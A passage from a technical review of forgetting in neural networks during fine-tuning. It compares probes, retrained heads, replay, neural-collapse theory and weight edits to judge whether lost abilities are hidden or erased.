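| Own head, before the second task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Own head, after the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Linear model on all activations, after the second task | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Linear model on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The linear model recovered 83% of the lost accuracy in the DenseNet and over 90% in the other two networks. The untrained networks did better than the 20% expected from guessing, but not nearly well enough to explain this recovery.

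However, the linear model could use features from every layer, while the network's head uses only those from the last. Before the second task, the linear model relied mostly on the final layers, and afterwards it relied more on earlier ones. The information was still somewhere in the network, but the features that reach the head may have lost some of it. In other tests, Ramasesh and colleagues also found most of the damage near the output. Resetting the highest layers to their weights from before the second task restored much of the first-task accuracy, as did retraining only the top few stages on the first task.

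Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment but probed each block of layers separately. The ResNet's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%, while the accuracy of a probe on its last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. The accuracy of probes on the five earlier blocks rose or fell by less than 1.3 points. So a probe on the last block alone recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the network had lost.

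That block had nevertheless changed a great deal. Ramasesh and colleagues compared its activations before and after the second task using a similarity score on which 1 means no change, and it scored 0.22. Rotating the features doesn't affect the score, but some other invertible changes lower it, so a low score shows that the features changed without showing that information was lost.

The loss of accuracy was larger over a longer sequence of tasks. Davari and colleagues trained a network on ten successive groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on the first group fell from 82.2% at the start to 20.8% at the end, when a probe still reached 64.8%. Replaying 20 stored images per class raised the final accuracy to 61.3% with the network's own head and 76.0% with the probe. Replay therefore improved accuracy by about 40 points when measured with the network's own head, but by only about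 11 when measured with the probe.

Output accuracy also understated the effect of network size. Making the network four times as wide raised final accuracy on the first task by 0.4 points when measured at the output and by 5.7 points when measured with a probe. Davari and colleagues concluded that in many common settings, plain fine-tuning loses no critical information about the old task. Their ten-task result suggests a weaker conclusion, since even a newly trained probe fell well short of the network's original accuracy.

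### Comparison with a network that never learned the task

A probe can also do well on classes that the network has never seen, because features that distinguish cats from trucks are of some use for distinguishing dogs from buses. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes deep forgetting look smaller than it is, because much of the accuracy that survives did not come from training on the old task.

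They trained a network on 19 successive groups of five classes from MiniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each group, they measured probe accuracy just before the network trained on it, just after, and again later. They then calculated what share of the gain had disappeared:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after − accuracy just before)

Suppose a probe scores 75% on a group before the network trains on it, 88% just after and 76% later. Training on the group added 13 points and 12 of them were later lost, so 92% of the gain is gone. The same loss looks much larger at the network's own output, because a head for an unseen task starts at chance and has further to rise and fall.

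By this measure, forgetting was about as severe in the features as in the output. For all but the first few groups, nearly all of the probe accuracy that a group had added disappeared as training continued.

To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained further networks on the same sequence with one group left out. They compared each network's probe accuracy on the omitted group with that of the full network. Right after training on the group, the full network led by 12 to 23 points. By the end of the sequence, its lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, with standard errors of up to 1.5 points. For the first group, the lead fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. The features that seemed to have survived from the first group were ones the network could also have learned from the later groups.

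This is close to a direct test of whether a capability was erased, because it compares the network with a similar one that never had the ability. The features had lost almost everything they had gained from each particular group. But each probe was trained on the group's full training set, so the test doesn't show whether the full network would have relearned the group from fewer examples.

The two sets of findings can both be right. In the two-task experiment of Davari and colleagues, the accuracy of the probe on the last block fell from 85.8% to 80.1%. If a network trained only on the second task would have reached 78%, training on the first task had added about 8 points and most of that gain was lost, but if it would have reached 50%, the loss was minor. Davari and colleagues did not train such a network. The untrained networks of Ramasesh and colleagues are a much weaker comparison because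 they lack even the general features that any image task would teach.

Hess and colleagues trained their networks from random weights on only five classes at a time, unlike a broadly trained model that goes through one round of narrow fine-tuning. But broad initial training may not be enough to protect the features. Hess and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kim and Han that found severe forgetting in the features of networks pretrained on half of a dataset's classes.

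How much information survives also depends on the training method. When Hess and colleagues used a form of distillation, the network kept some information specific to the sixth group, which was their test case. Replay with 20 images per class and a penalty on changing important weights did not clearly preserve any.

### Pretrained language models

An ability that a probe finds in a language model may date from pretraining. In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) fine-tuned models on CLINC150, a set of digital-assistant requests sorted into 150 intents. The models learned ten intents at a time over 15 rounds. Their accuracy with their own classifiers fell from about 98% to 10%, but the accuracy of a linear probe on all 150 intents barely dropped after the first round. Zheng, Qiu and Ma attribute the forgetting to the classifier rather than the language model.

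Their measurements from before the fine-tuning support a narrower conclusion. For Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the probe scored 91.1% on CLINC150 both before the model had trained on any of the intents and after it had trained on all of them. The fine-tuning didn't damage the features that separate the intents, but it didn't improve them either, so the probe cannot show whether the model retained anything that the 15 rounds taught it.

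Probes reached high accuracy on this task even when the model's weights were random. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer architecture resists forgetting. But the task may be so easy that a probe can do it with almost any features, in which case high accuracy is little evidence of what a model has retained.

FewRel, which tests extracting relations from sentences, is more informative because the pretrained features do much worse on it. The same model's probe accuracy was 52.2% before the fine-tuning and 77.4% at the end of the sequence, so its features still held something it had learned. But the score is an average over all the rounds, including the most recent, and Zheng and colleagues attribute most such gains to a general adaptation to the type of task. Showing whether the model kept what was specific to the early relations would take a comparison like that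 of Hess and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues also examined what had gone wrong in the head and found that the old classes' weight vectors had shifted relative to the features they were supposed to match. The new classes' vectors were not longer than the old ones, so rescaling them would not have helped. Similarly, Mai and colleagues found that equalizing the lengths of the vectors in image classifiers recovered little.

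On this basis they designed a method that trains the backbone only in the first round and then freezes it. The head weights for each class are also frozen once the model has learned that class. The method scores each class by the angle between its weights and the features, so long weight vectors have no advantage. With no stored examples, final accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 9.3% to 76.0%, and to 84.5% when the head also reserved places for future classes. This shows that features from the first round are good enough for most of the later intents, but not that they would have survived further training, since the backbone isn't trained again.

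### Three measurements that disagree

Kim and colleagues compared several ways of measuring forgetting on the same models, using seven datasets of topics, intents and relations arranged in sequences of 5 to 15 tasks. They scored old tasks with the model's own head, with a linear probe, and with measures that need no trained classifier. For each method, they averaged the change in scores from just after the model learned a task to the end of the sequence.

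One of these classifier-free measures clusters the features without using the labels, then checks how well the clusters match the true classes. Another is nearest-class-mean accuracy, which Mai and colleagues also used. Such measures show how clearly the classes are separated in the features as they are, without training a probe to find the directions that separate them best.

In generative language models after plain sequential fine-tuning, accuracy at the models' own output fell by 86.7 points on average. Probe accuracy hardly changed for most models and training methods. Clustering scores fell more than probe accuracy but less than output accuracy. Kim and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the features did change, but only partially, and that output accuracy exaggerates the change while a probe can compensate for it.

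In the classifier-free scores, models whose features kept more of their old structure tended to gain less from new tasks. This held for every clustering method and every model tested. Part of the relation is automatic, because retention and gain are both calculated from the score just after learning a task. But the other two approaches also use that score for both quantities, and they showed no consistent pattern. A method may therefore appear to preserve old abilities simply because it changes the backbone very little.

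Clustering results depend on the number of clusters and the scaling of the features, and a class that forms two separate clusters may score badly even though a simple head could recognize it. A fall in the clustering score is therefore evidence of feature drift, but only weak evidence of erasure.

### Retraining only the language model's head

Kim and colleagues retrained only the head and recovered about three quarters of the accuracy missing after plain fine-tuning. After training with L2KD, a method that learns each new task from a separate teacher model and replays old examples that the model itself generates, retraining the head raised average accuracy from 40.7% to 95.6%, within a point of joint training. The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama-3.2-1B, one of their three models.

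| | Plain fine-tuning, own head | Plain fine-tuning, retrained head | L2KD, own head | L2KD, retrained head | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED (relations) | 12.2 | 98.6 | 31.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 |
| Banking77 (intents) | 11.6 | 79.5 | 51.6 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| CLINC150 (intents) | 5.9 | 74.9 | 26.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| FewRel (relations) | 8.4 | 51.3 | 32.8 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Three topic datasets | 19.5 | 73.1 | 63.2 | 93.8 | 95.5 |

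After plain fine-tuning, the model scored about 12% on both TACRED and Banking77. Retraining the head closed the whole gap on TACRED but left a 17-point gap on Banking77. With L2KD, this model was missing at most 1.7 points on any dataset.

These figures measure how well the old tasks can be recovered, not how accurate a working system would be, because the head is retrained on each old task before it is tested. On FewRel, this retraining used about 4,200 labelled sentences per task. The head also has, in effect, an easier choice than the jointly trained model, which must choose among all 80 relations, because a head that has just trained on one task's ten relations will rarely answer with a relation from another task.

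They also tried a more practical version, which retrains a single head for all the tasks at once on a small set of stored examples, roughly one per class. In separate runs of Llama-3.2-1B with plain fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 61.7% on TACRED with 64 examples, from 27.0% to 50.6% on Banking77 with 84, and from 47.6% to 67.5% on CLINC150 with 180. From one example, the head can learn which label belongs to a group of similar inputs, but it can hardly learn what the group looks like, so the features must already have contained most of the grouping.

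It is less clear whether the grouping came from the old tasks or from pretraining. For comparison, Kim and colleagues list a method that only fits a classifier to the pretrained model's frozen features. It reaches between 93% and 97% on each of the five rows in the table. Much of what the retrained head recovers could therefore be knowledge from pretraining that the fine-tuning left intact. That would still count as a hidden ability, but it would not be evidence that the model retained what it learned in earlier fine-tuning.

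### The part a new head does not recover

Three other results make it doubtful that the 44 points missing on FewRel measure what fine-tuning erased, although Kim and colleagues suggest reading a large remainder as lost representation.

With Pythia-410m, the retrained head reached 51.3% on FewRel after plain fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues gave the same model the same kind of fine-tuning, and their linear probe reached 77.4% while choosing among all 80 relations. The probe trained for 20 passes over its data and the head for only three. Details of the fine-tuning may differ between the two studies, but a better-fitted linear readout seems able to recover a good deal of information that the retrained head missed.

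The classifier-free measures support the same conclusion. In the separate Llama runs, nearest-class-mean accuracy on old FewRel tasks fell by only 2.9 points after plain fine-tuning, and the clustering score did not fall at all. On TACRED, where a retrained head recovered everything, the two scores fell by 6.0 and 14.6 points. TACRED therefore shows more damage than FewRel on these measures, but less with a retrained head. The comparison with the table is loose because forgetting at the output was milder in these runs, but a large loss of information should still have left some trace in the features.

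The retraining procedure may also contribute. Kim and colleagues trained the head to produce only the first token of each label, but counted an answer as correct only if the model generated the whole label. L2KD reached 95% on FewRel under the same rule, so the rule alone can't be the cause. It could still lower plain fine-tuning's score more, if plain fine-tuning had also damaged the model's ability to complete the old labels.

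### Checking what the probe learned by itself

A probe with enough training data may learn a task that the network never represented in any useful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe reads a word's features and labels the word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The network cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

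selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if selectivity is low, a high score on the real task doesn't show whether the features encode the property. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers and about as accurate. This is one reason studies of forgetting mostly use linear probes.

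In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes clearly passed the check. The paper's small networks tracked quantities through a sequence, such as the state of a set of nested brackets. On the bracket task, probes scored 100% with the real labels and about 24% with labels shuffled between sequences, the same as a guess based on position alone.

Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that adds a trained prompt to the model scored 74.5% on randomly assigned tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the features. Features generally reveal which word they came from, so a probe can use them to look up a tag that depends only on the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds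 that real tags depend on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task gives each word only one tag. The control task therefore rewards pure memorization, which the real task does not.

Another approach is to measure how easily a probe learns the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the features. If the features make a task easy, a probe predicts the labels well after few examples, so the message is short. This measure suits the question of erasure better than final accuracy does, because hidden and erased abilities also differ in how much training it takes to restore them.

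Memorization is less of a problem when comparing scores before and after fine-tuning. Both copies of the network get the same kind of probe and the same data, so whatever the probe can learn unaided should raise both scores. But it could raise them so close to the maximum that a real loss no longer shows. Fitting the probe on fewer examples would make such a loss easier to see. Davari and colleagues did something similar when they classified images by the nearest class average, using five random images per class. On the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, this gave 48.0% accuracy, against 20.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned network's own head. However, they had trained the backbone with a different loss function, which pulls images of the same class together, so the gain isn't due to the new readout alone.

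None of these checks can distinguish between what the network learned from the old task and what it learned elsewhere. Hess and colleagues made that distinction possible by training networks without one of the tasks. Doing the same for a large language model would mean repeating the pretraining without the capability in question, which is rarely affordable.

### What successful and failed probes establish

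A probe may decode information that the network itself does not use. This objection is strongest against probes that read the middle of a network. The linear model of Ramasesh and colleagues used features from early layers, which the network's own head does not receive directly, so its success did not mean that changing the head would restore the old task. But a linear probe on the last layer has the same form as the head, so its weights could replace the head's, and the network would then give the probe's answers. Retraining a language model's head is a stronger test, because the model has to generate the label itself.

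A linear probe can also fail when the information is present but a weighted sum cannot extract it. On FewRel, for instance, Zheng and colleagues got only 52.2% from a linear probe on the original features of Pythia-410m. For the same model, Kim and colleagues list 94.6% for the classifier on fixed features, which first transforms them nonlinearly. The two studies may have extracted the features differently, but the 42-point gap suggests that the linear probe missed much of the information.

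The choice among simple probes matters too. Zheng and colleagues scored the same features with four kinds of probe and found that a trained linear layer consistently did best, while comparing inputs with plain class averages did worst. They attribute this to the features all pointing in roughly the same direction. The class averages point that way too, so every input looks similar to every class, and small but reliable differences get lost. A trained layer can pick out the directions in which the classes differ and ignore the one they share.

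*Refit the Probe* tried a stronger probe on models in which a linear probe had read a property poorly, with scores of 0.560 and 0.572 in two layers. The stronger probe, which had a hidden layer, did slightly worse, at 0.525 and 0.517, so the weak result did not come from the restriction to linear readouts. Because a stronger probe can learn more by itself, its failures are more convincing than a linear probe's, but its successes are less convincing.

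## Small models that show the mechanism

A logit correction or a new head shows how much of an ability survives fine-tuning, but not how the training hid or destroyed it. Masip and colleagues, Lanzillotta and colleagues, and Palit and colleagues each try to derive the mechanism from the training steps. They start with a model simple enough to describe with equations, then look for the same behaviour in larger networks.

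### Patterns that turn, fade and overlap

In Masip and colleagues' framework, each pattern has a direction φ and an allocated capacity, which falls when other patterns' directions overlap with its own. Suppose a layer has two patterns whose directions have length 1 and are 60° apart, giving each a capacity of 0.8. If training turns the directions until they are 30° apart, both capacities fall to 0.57. If training instead halves the length of the first direction, the first pattern's capacity falls to 0.5 and the second's rises to 0.94. Later layers can adapt when a direction turns or changes length without losing capacity, but they cannot restore lost capacity.

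To find out when training does which, Masip and colleagues built what they call a feature-reader model. Its input is a list of how strongly each pattern is present, f_i(x). The model multiplies each direction by that strength and adds up the results, and a readout w turns the sum into a prediction ŷ(x). When the model trains on a second task with a squared-error loss, each step changes a pattern's direction on average by

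Δφ_i = −η E[(ŷ(x) − y(x)) f_i(x)] w

where η is the learning rate, y(x) is the correct output and E is the average over the new task's data.

If a pattern never occurs in the new data, f_i(x) is always zero and its direction doesn't change. An old ability is therefore safest when the new task uses entirely different patterns. Even then, weight decay, a common addition to training, can damage the ability because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the data involve that weight.

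If a pattern does occur in the new task's data, its representation moves along that task's readout for as long as the errors correlate with the pattern. From the equation, the worst case appears to be a pattern with opposite roles in the two tasks, such as a yellow patch that used to raise the output and now has to lower it. Adding independent readouts leaves fewer safe directions, because a direction is safe only if it is at right angles to all of them. With p independent readouts in an m-dimensional space, only m − p dimensions are safe.

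The test used 80 patterns in 20 dimensions and five consecutive tasks, with five readouts per task. When the tasks used separate patterns, the model lost almost none of its old performance. When the tasks shared all their patterns and each pattern kept its role, the old readouts lost 21% of their performance, but newly fitted readouts lost almost nothing. The loss occurred entirely at the readout, because training had lengthened the shared directions and the old readouts picked up too strong a signal.

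When the shared patterns had opposite roles, the old readouts lost 33% and new ones still lost 16%, even though the patterns' capacity had increased. Capacity therefore doesn't explain all the loss that remains with a new readout. Masip and colleagues suggest that training rearranged the directions and mixed up patterns that must stay distinct for the old task. This can happen while capacity increases because capacity is an average, which can rise even if one important pair moves closer together.

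The largest loss, 36%, came from patterns that were present in the new task but irrelevant to it. Nothing in the new training rewards keeping such patterns distinct. This may also explain why several earlier studies, cited in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), found the most forgetting when old and new data were moderately similar. Narrow fine-tuning data probably contain many such irrelevant patterns, since a photograph of a mug also shows a table, a wall and a shadow.

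When Masip and colleagues added more layers in front of the readout, capacity fell much further for tasks with shared patterns, and even tasks with separate patterns, the best case, lost some performance. The added layers were linear, so they gave the model no new abilities. The only change was that several sets of weights had to stay coordinated to keep a direction in place.

They then looked for the same changes in a small vision transformer trained on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a separate head for each pair. Because a real network's patterns are unknown, they estimated the patterns with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of several models using one shared list of patterns. As training continued, the main patterns of earlier tasks became weaker but did not overlap much more. To test whether misaligned readouts caused the forgetting, they rebuilt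 each old head from the new directions of its five most important patterns. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped on the others, so they attributed most of the lost accuracy to the weaker patterns.

That result is weaker evidence of erasure than a failed linear probe would be, because the rebuilt heads used only five patterns and gave them their original importance. A trained head could have amplified the patterns that had faded. Under the capacity formula, a fading pattern loses capacity only if other patterns overlap it. The result also depends on the setup, because overlap grew more when all ten classes shared one head.

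### Old classes in unused directions

Lanzillotta and colleagues study whole classes instead of individual patterns. Their analysis builds on neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). It appears when a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making errors on its training data. The features of all the training images in a class converge on a single point, the class mean. The class means become equally distant from their common centre and spread out as evenly as possible around it, so three classes end up 120° apart. The head's weight vector for each class lines up with the direction from the centre to that class's mean, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

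Measured from their overall average, the means of K classes span at most K − 1 dimensions. If the backbone produces 512 numbers and the current task has ten classes, the head uses only nine dimensions. Changes in the other 503 don't affect the loss, so its gradient there is zero.

Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that without replay, a network eventually treats old classes like classes it has never seen. They followed a network through ten CIFAR-100 tasks and measured how much of each class mean lay in the dimensions that the current task used. For old classes, this share dropped to nearly zero soon after a new task began, matching the level for classes the network had yet to learn. Any remaining differences between the old class means were now in the dimensions that the current task did not use.

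Only weight decay acts on those dimensions. If μ_c(0) is the mean of old class c there once the collapse has set in, then after t more steps it is

μ_c(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t μ_c(0)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The main CIFAR-100 experiments used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, so the mean loses one part in 100,000 of its length at each step. By the paper's settings, a task lasted about 15,600 steps. If the formula held throughout, the mean would shrink by about 14% during one further task and to about a quarter of its length during nine.

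Shrinking alone would not stop a linear probe, which could simply use larger weights. But the images of an old class also scatter around their mean, and the part of this scatter in the dimensions now in use doesn't shrink. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore compare the squared distance between two old class means with the total scatter of the two classes. Apart from constant factors, this ratio behaves like

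v^(2t) / (β + v^(2t)), with v = 1 − ηλ

where β is the squared length of the current classes' means. As v^(2t) shrinks, the old classes become harder to separate. Without weight decay, v is 1 and the ratio falls only if β grows. Weight decay also keeps β from growing, so the formula doesn't settle whether more of it would make forgetting better or worse.

The derivation has weak points. It relies on first-order approximations of how the features change, and it applies a result about the current training data to old classes. It also describes the end of training, but most of the drop in output accuracy may happen early. A short fine-tuning run might stop before any collapse, although the pretrained networks in these experiments collapsed sooner than those trained from scratch.

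Language models fit the theory less well. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the theory's usual conditions, which include training past zero error and having no nearly identical features with different labels. Ordinary text breaks the second condition because the same words can have many continuations.

### Why replay helps the features before the head

With replay, old classes still appear in the loss, which keeps part of their features in the dimensions the head uses. Lanzillotta and colleagues model an old class as a mixture of the fully collapsed state it would reach if all its data were replayed, with share π, and the state of an unseen class, with share 1 − π. The ratio of distance to scatter then settles at a level proportional to π² / (1 − π)² instead of falling to zero.

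In this sense, any amount of replay keeps the old classes separable, but the guarantee can be weak. The expression equals 1 when π is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when π is 0.1. The mixture is also an assumption, which the researchers supported with measurements but did not derive from the training steps.

For the main experiments, they split three image datasets into ten tasks each and varied the share of old data available for replay from none to all. They measured both shallow and deep forgetting, and trained the linear probes on the full data. In the networks trained from scratch, deep forgetting fell quickly as the share of old data rose from zero. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly, and the gap between them closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own output head.

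This has limits when the network has very few features. Lanzillotta and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into four tasks and passed the features through a layer of only ten numbers, to imitate language models, which have far more possible outputs than features. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on old tasks when it replayed 5% of the old data.

| | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
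|---|---|---|
| New classes in each task, one shared head | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Same labels in each task, new kinds of image | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| New classes in each task, separate heads | 18.5 | 14.9 |

The shared head again hid a lot of surviving information, but a new head would still have left a loss of at least 26 points. When the network has little capacity, a small amount of replay doesn't prevent deep forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues report a similar limit in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). Replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, but the models' limited capacity kept it from falling below a certain level.

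Lanzillotta and colleagues argue that the head improves more slowly because the stored images contain little information about their class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 1% replay keeps five per class. The network fits these five so closely that their features are almost identical.

Suppose the features of the stored kettles all end up at (1, 0) and those of the stored mugs at (−1, 0). A head that outputs "kettle" when the first number is positive classifies them all correctly, and so does one that outputs "kettle" when the sum of the two numbers is positive. If another kettle's features are (1, −2), the first head is right and the second labels it a mug. The paper calls the head underdetermined because training on the stored images doesn't favor one of these heads over the other. The head may therefore put the boundary in the wrong place even though the features separate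 the classes.

The stored images also give the wrong class means, which lie farther from the centre than the true ones. To measure the effect of both errors, the researchers built simple classifiers from the mean and scatter of each class. Accuracy fell when they replaced the true means with those of the stored images. When they took the scatter from the stored images as well, accuracy fell below that of the network's own head. Wu and colleagues had avoided this problem by fitting their logit correction on held-out images.

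The pretrained networks in the main experiments showed almost no deep forgetting, even with minimal replay. The tests on these networks were the closest to ordinary fine-tuning, so the result supports the view that fine-tuning mostly leaves such features usable. However, the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so their original features may have separated many of the new classes from the start, as with the language models of Zheng and colleagues.

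### How old facts collapse and return

Neither of these models explains the fine-tuning run described earlier in which old facts disappeared and then partly came back without replay. Palit and colleagues reproduced that behaviour in a network with just two layers of weights. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and an answer from a small vocabulary. The keys are lists of numbers of the form

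k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is the same for all facts, e_i is random and specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns a key into a hidden state h. A normalization step rescales h to a fixed length, and the second layer, the head, scores the possible answers.

The network first learns two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers come from different halves of the vocabulary. It then trains only on new facts with answers from B's half. A gradient step on a new fact b also moves the hidden state of an old fact a, in proportion to k_a · k_b. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles, so this product is close to α for every pair. The old states therefore move at a rate of approximately

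dh_a/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states, averaged over those facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact it is, so they all move together.

Early in fine-tuning this average is large, because all the new facts have answers in the same half of the vocabulary. The shared movement raises the scores of that half for every question, old or new. In the simulations, recall of A fell to 17%, but for 93% of the facts in A, the right answer still scored highest among the answers in its own half. Mai and colleagues found a similar result when they restricted their classifier's choices to the absent classes.

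Normalization brings the old facts back. Because it fixes the length of the hidden state, the part specific to each fact shrinks as the shared part grows. At first this lowers the loss, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers and the shared part interferes with them. Training then shrinks the shared part for both new and old facts.

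To put this in a formula, let s be the size of the shared shift and σ the size of a new fact's specific part. The shift grows as long as

σ γ_shared > s γ_specific

where each γ measures how far that part of the state favours the right answers over the network's current predictions. The shared part can only point to the correct half of the vocabulary, so γ_shared drops to about zero once the network has learned which half that is. The other term, γ_specific, begins negative and turns positive as the network learns the individual facts, which reverses the shift. The reversal takes a while, because a fact's own error affects its state with a weight of one over the number of new facts. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the shared part of the errors has 64 times that weight.

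The slow erosion happens because the products k_a · k_b are only approximately equal to α. Each new fact therefore also gives each old one a small shift specific to that pair, and nothing in the equations reverses these shifts. When the network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact.

Palit and colleagues checked the split by removing the part of the first layer's update that acts on μ. When recall of A was at its lowest, this removal raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same removal raised recall from 55% to 91%, so by then some of the loss was no longer due to the shift.

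The full pattern of collapse, recovery and erosion needs three conditions:

- The keys must share some structure. With a smaller α, the collapse slows down until only gradual forgetting is left.
- The new answers must be concentrated in one region. If they come from the whole vocabulary, the errors mostly cancel in the average and again there is only gradual forgetting.
- The network must normalize its hidden states. Without this, or with a ReLU in its place, A collapses and never recovers.

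The equations assume small training steps and keys with many dimensions, and the condition on s also assumes that all the new facts have the same shift and specific size. Real facts are less uniform, so Palit and colleagues next tested an eight-layer transformer that had learned facts about 4,000 invented people. They fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose attributes all came from one half of the possible values. When recall was lowest, the model recalled 12% of the old facts with answers in the other half, but for 86% of these facts it still ranked the right answer first within that half.

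They then averaged the change in logits over all the old facts about the same attribute, such as birthplace, and subtracted this average. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Because the average is the same for everyone's birthplace, it contains no information about where any particular person was born. Computing the average requires the old facts, so the method is a measurement and not a practical repair.

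### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

The transformer's training data was designed to meet the conditions. Palit and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary language model behaves the same way. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and tracked its recall of 422 general facts, such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship. The model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. In one run, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In another, they were about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

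Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% in both runs. The original model had got 54 of these facts wrong, but for 47 of them the right answer was already more likely than any other possible answer, and only text that wasn't an answer ranked higher. All the newly recalled facts were among these 47. Fine-tuning on documents that state facts had made answers in general more likely, which exposed abilities that were hidden in the original model.

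When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts fell to 28% and then partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, but when they were about real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much can be inferred about the answers from the new questions. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training doesn't remove it. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer. This explanation is still tentative, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the results come from only one model.

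The researchers then tried to undo the shift by editing the weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. They removed the largest part from each of the 112 matrices in the model's transformer blocks. As a control, they removed a random part of the same size. The table gives recall in percent for the smaller of two sets of invented people.

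| | Old facts, fine-tuned | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, fine-tuned | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products, step 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products, step 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

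By step 400, further training on invented people had raised recall only 10 points from its low, while the edit raised it to 70%. In the run with real products, the edit recovered 24 of the 32 points lost by that step. Most of the missing facts were therefore hidden in both runs, even though recall in the products run never recovered without the edit.

The edit might recover old facts only because it moves the weights part of the way back to the original model, since undoing the whole update would restore every old fact. The random control does little to rule this out, because a random direction in a large matrix hardly overlaps with anything the model computes, so removing it should have almost no effect. A comparison at equal recall of the new facts is more convincing. With real products, the edited model recalled 21%, 34% and 66% of the new facts at three checkpoints, and 88%, 88% and 79%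 of the old ones. When ordinary fine-tuning first reached the same levels on the new facts, recall of the old ones was 81%, 73% and 72%. The edit therefore did more than undo part of the training.

It still reduced recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% in one run and from 100% to 66% in the other. The direction that hid the old facts also carried part of what the model had learned about the new ones.

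### Where the accounts place the damage

In all three accounts, a change is reversible if it affects all the old items in the same way, but it can be lasting if it alters how they relate to one another. If training rotates all of a layer's directions together, the angles between them stay the same and a new readout can recover every pattern. Old classes move together out of the dimensions in use, while the differences between them fade slowly in the unused dimensions. In the two-layer network and the transformer trained on invented people, the right answer to most old facts still ranked first within its own half after the common shift.

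The accounts differ on which part of the network hides the ability. Masip and colleagues say any later computation can hide it if that computation no longer matches the layer before it. Lanzillotta and colleagues place the fault in the head, which draws its boundaries from too few examples. Palit and colleagues place it mostly before the head. When they restored the original attention weights that write information into the transformer's hidden states, 84% of the common shift disappeared. Restoring the weights that decide which words to attend to removed 11%. In the two-layer network, the head stored only a small part of the bias, and freezing the head during fine-tuning raised the recovered recall from 56% to 61%.

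A bias toward the new answers therefore doesn't have to come from changes in the head's own weights.

Replay also works differently for classes and for facts. A few stored images of kettles show much of what other kettles look like, but knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help a model recall anyone else's. Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 old facts in the two-layer network and tested it on the others. Replay raised the lowest recall from 17% to 50%, because it counteracted the common shift, but it raised final recall only from 54% to 62%. Replay can therefore keep unrelated facts accessible for a time without protecting them from erosion.

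Palit and colleagues prevented the collapse by blocking the shared part of every update, but this did not help in the long run either. The network still learned the new facts, and after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of the old ones, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning.

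## Varying how long and how hard the model is fine-tuned

Palit and colleagues found that fine-tuning first pushed old facts out of the output together, then eroded them one by one. If other abilities follow the same course, whether fine-tuning hides or erases an ability depends on how many steps the model takes and how large they are. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues tested this on an ability they could define exactly, following some models for up to 10 million steps.

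### A grammar with half its rules deleted

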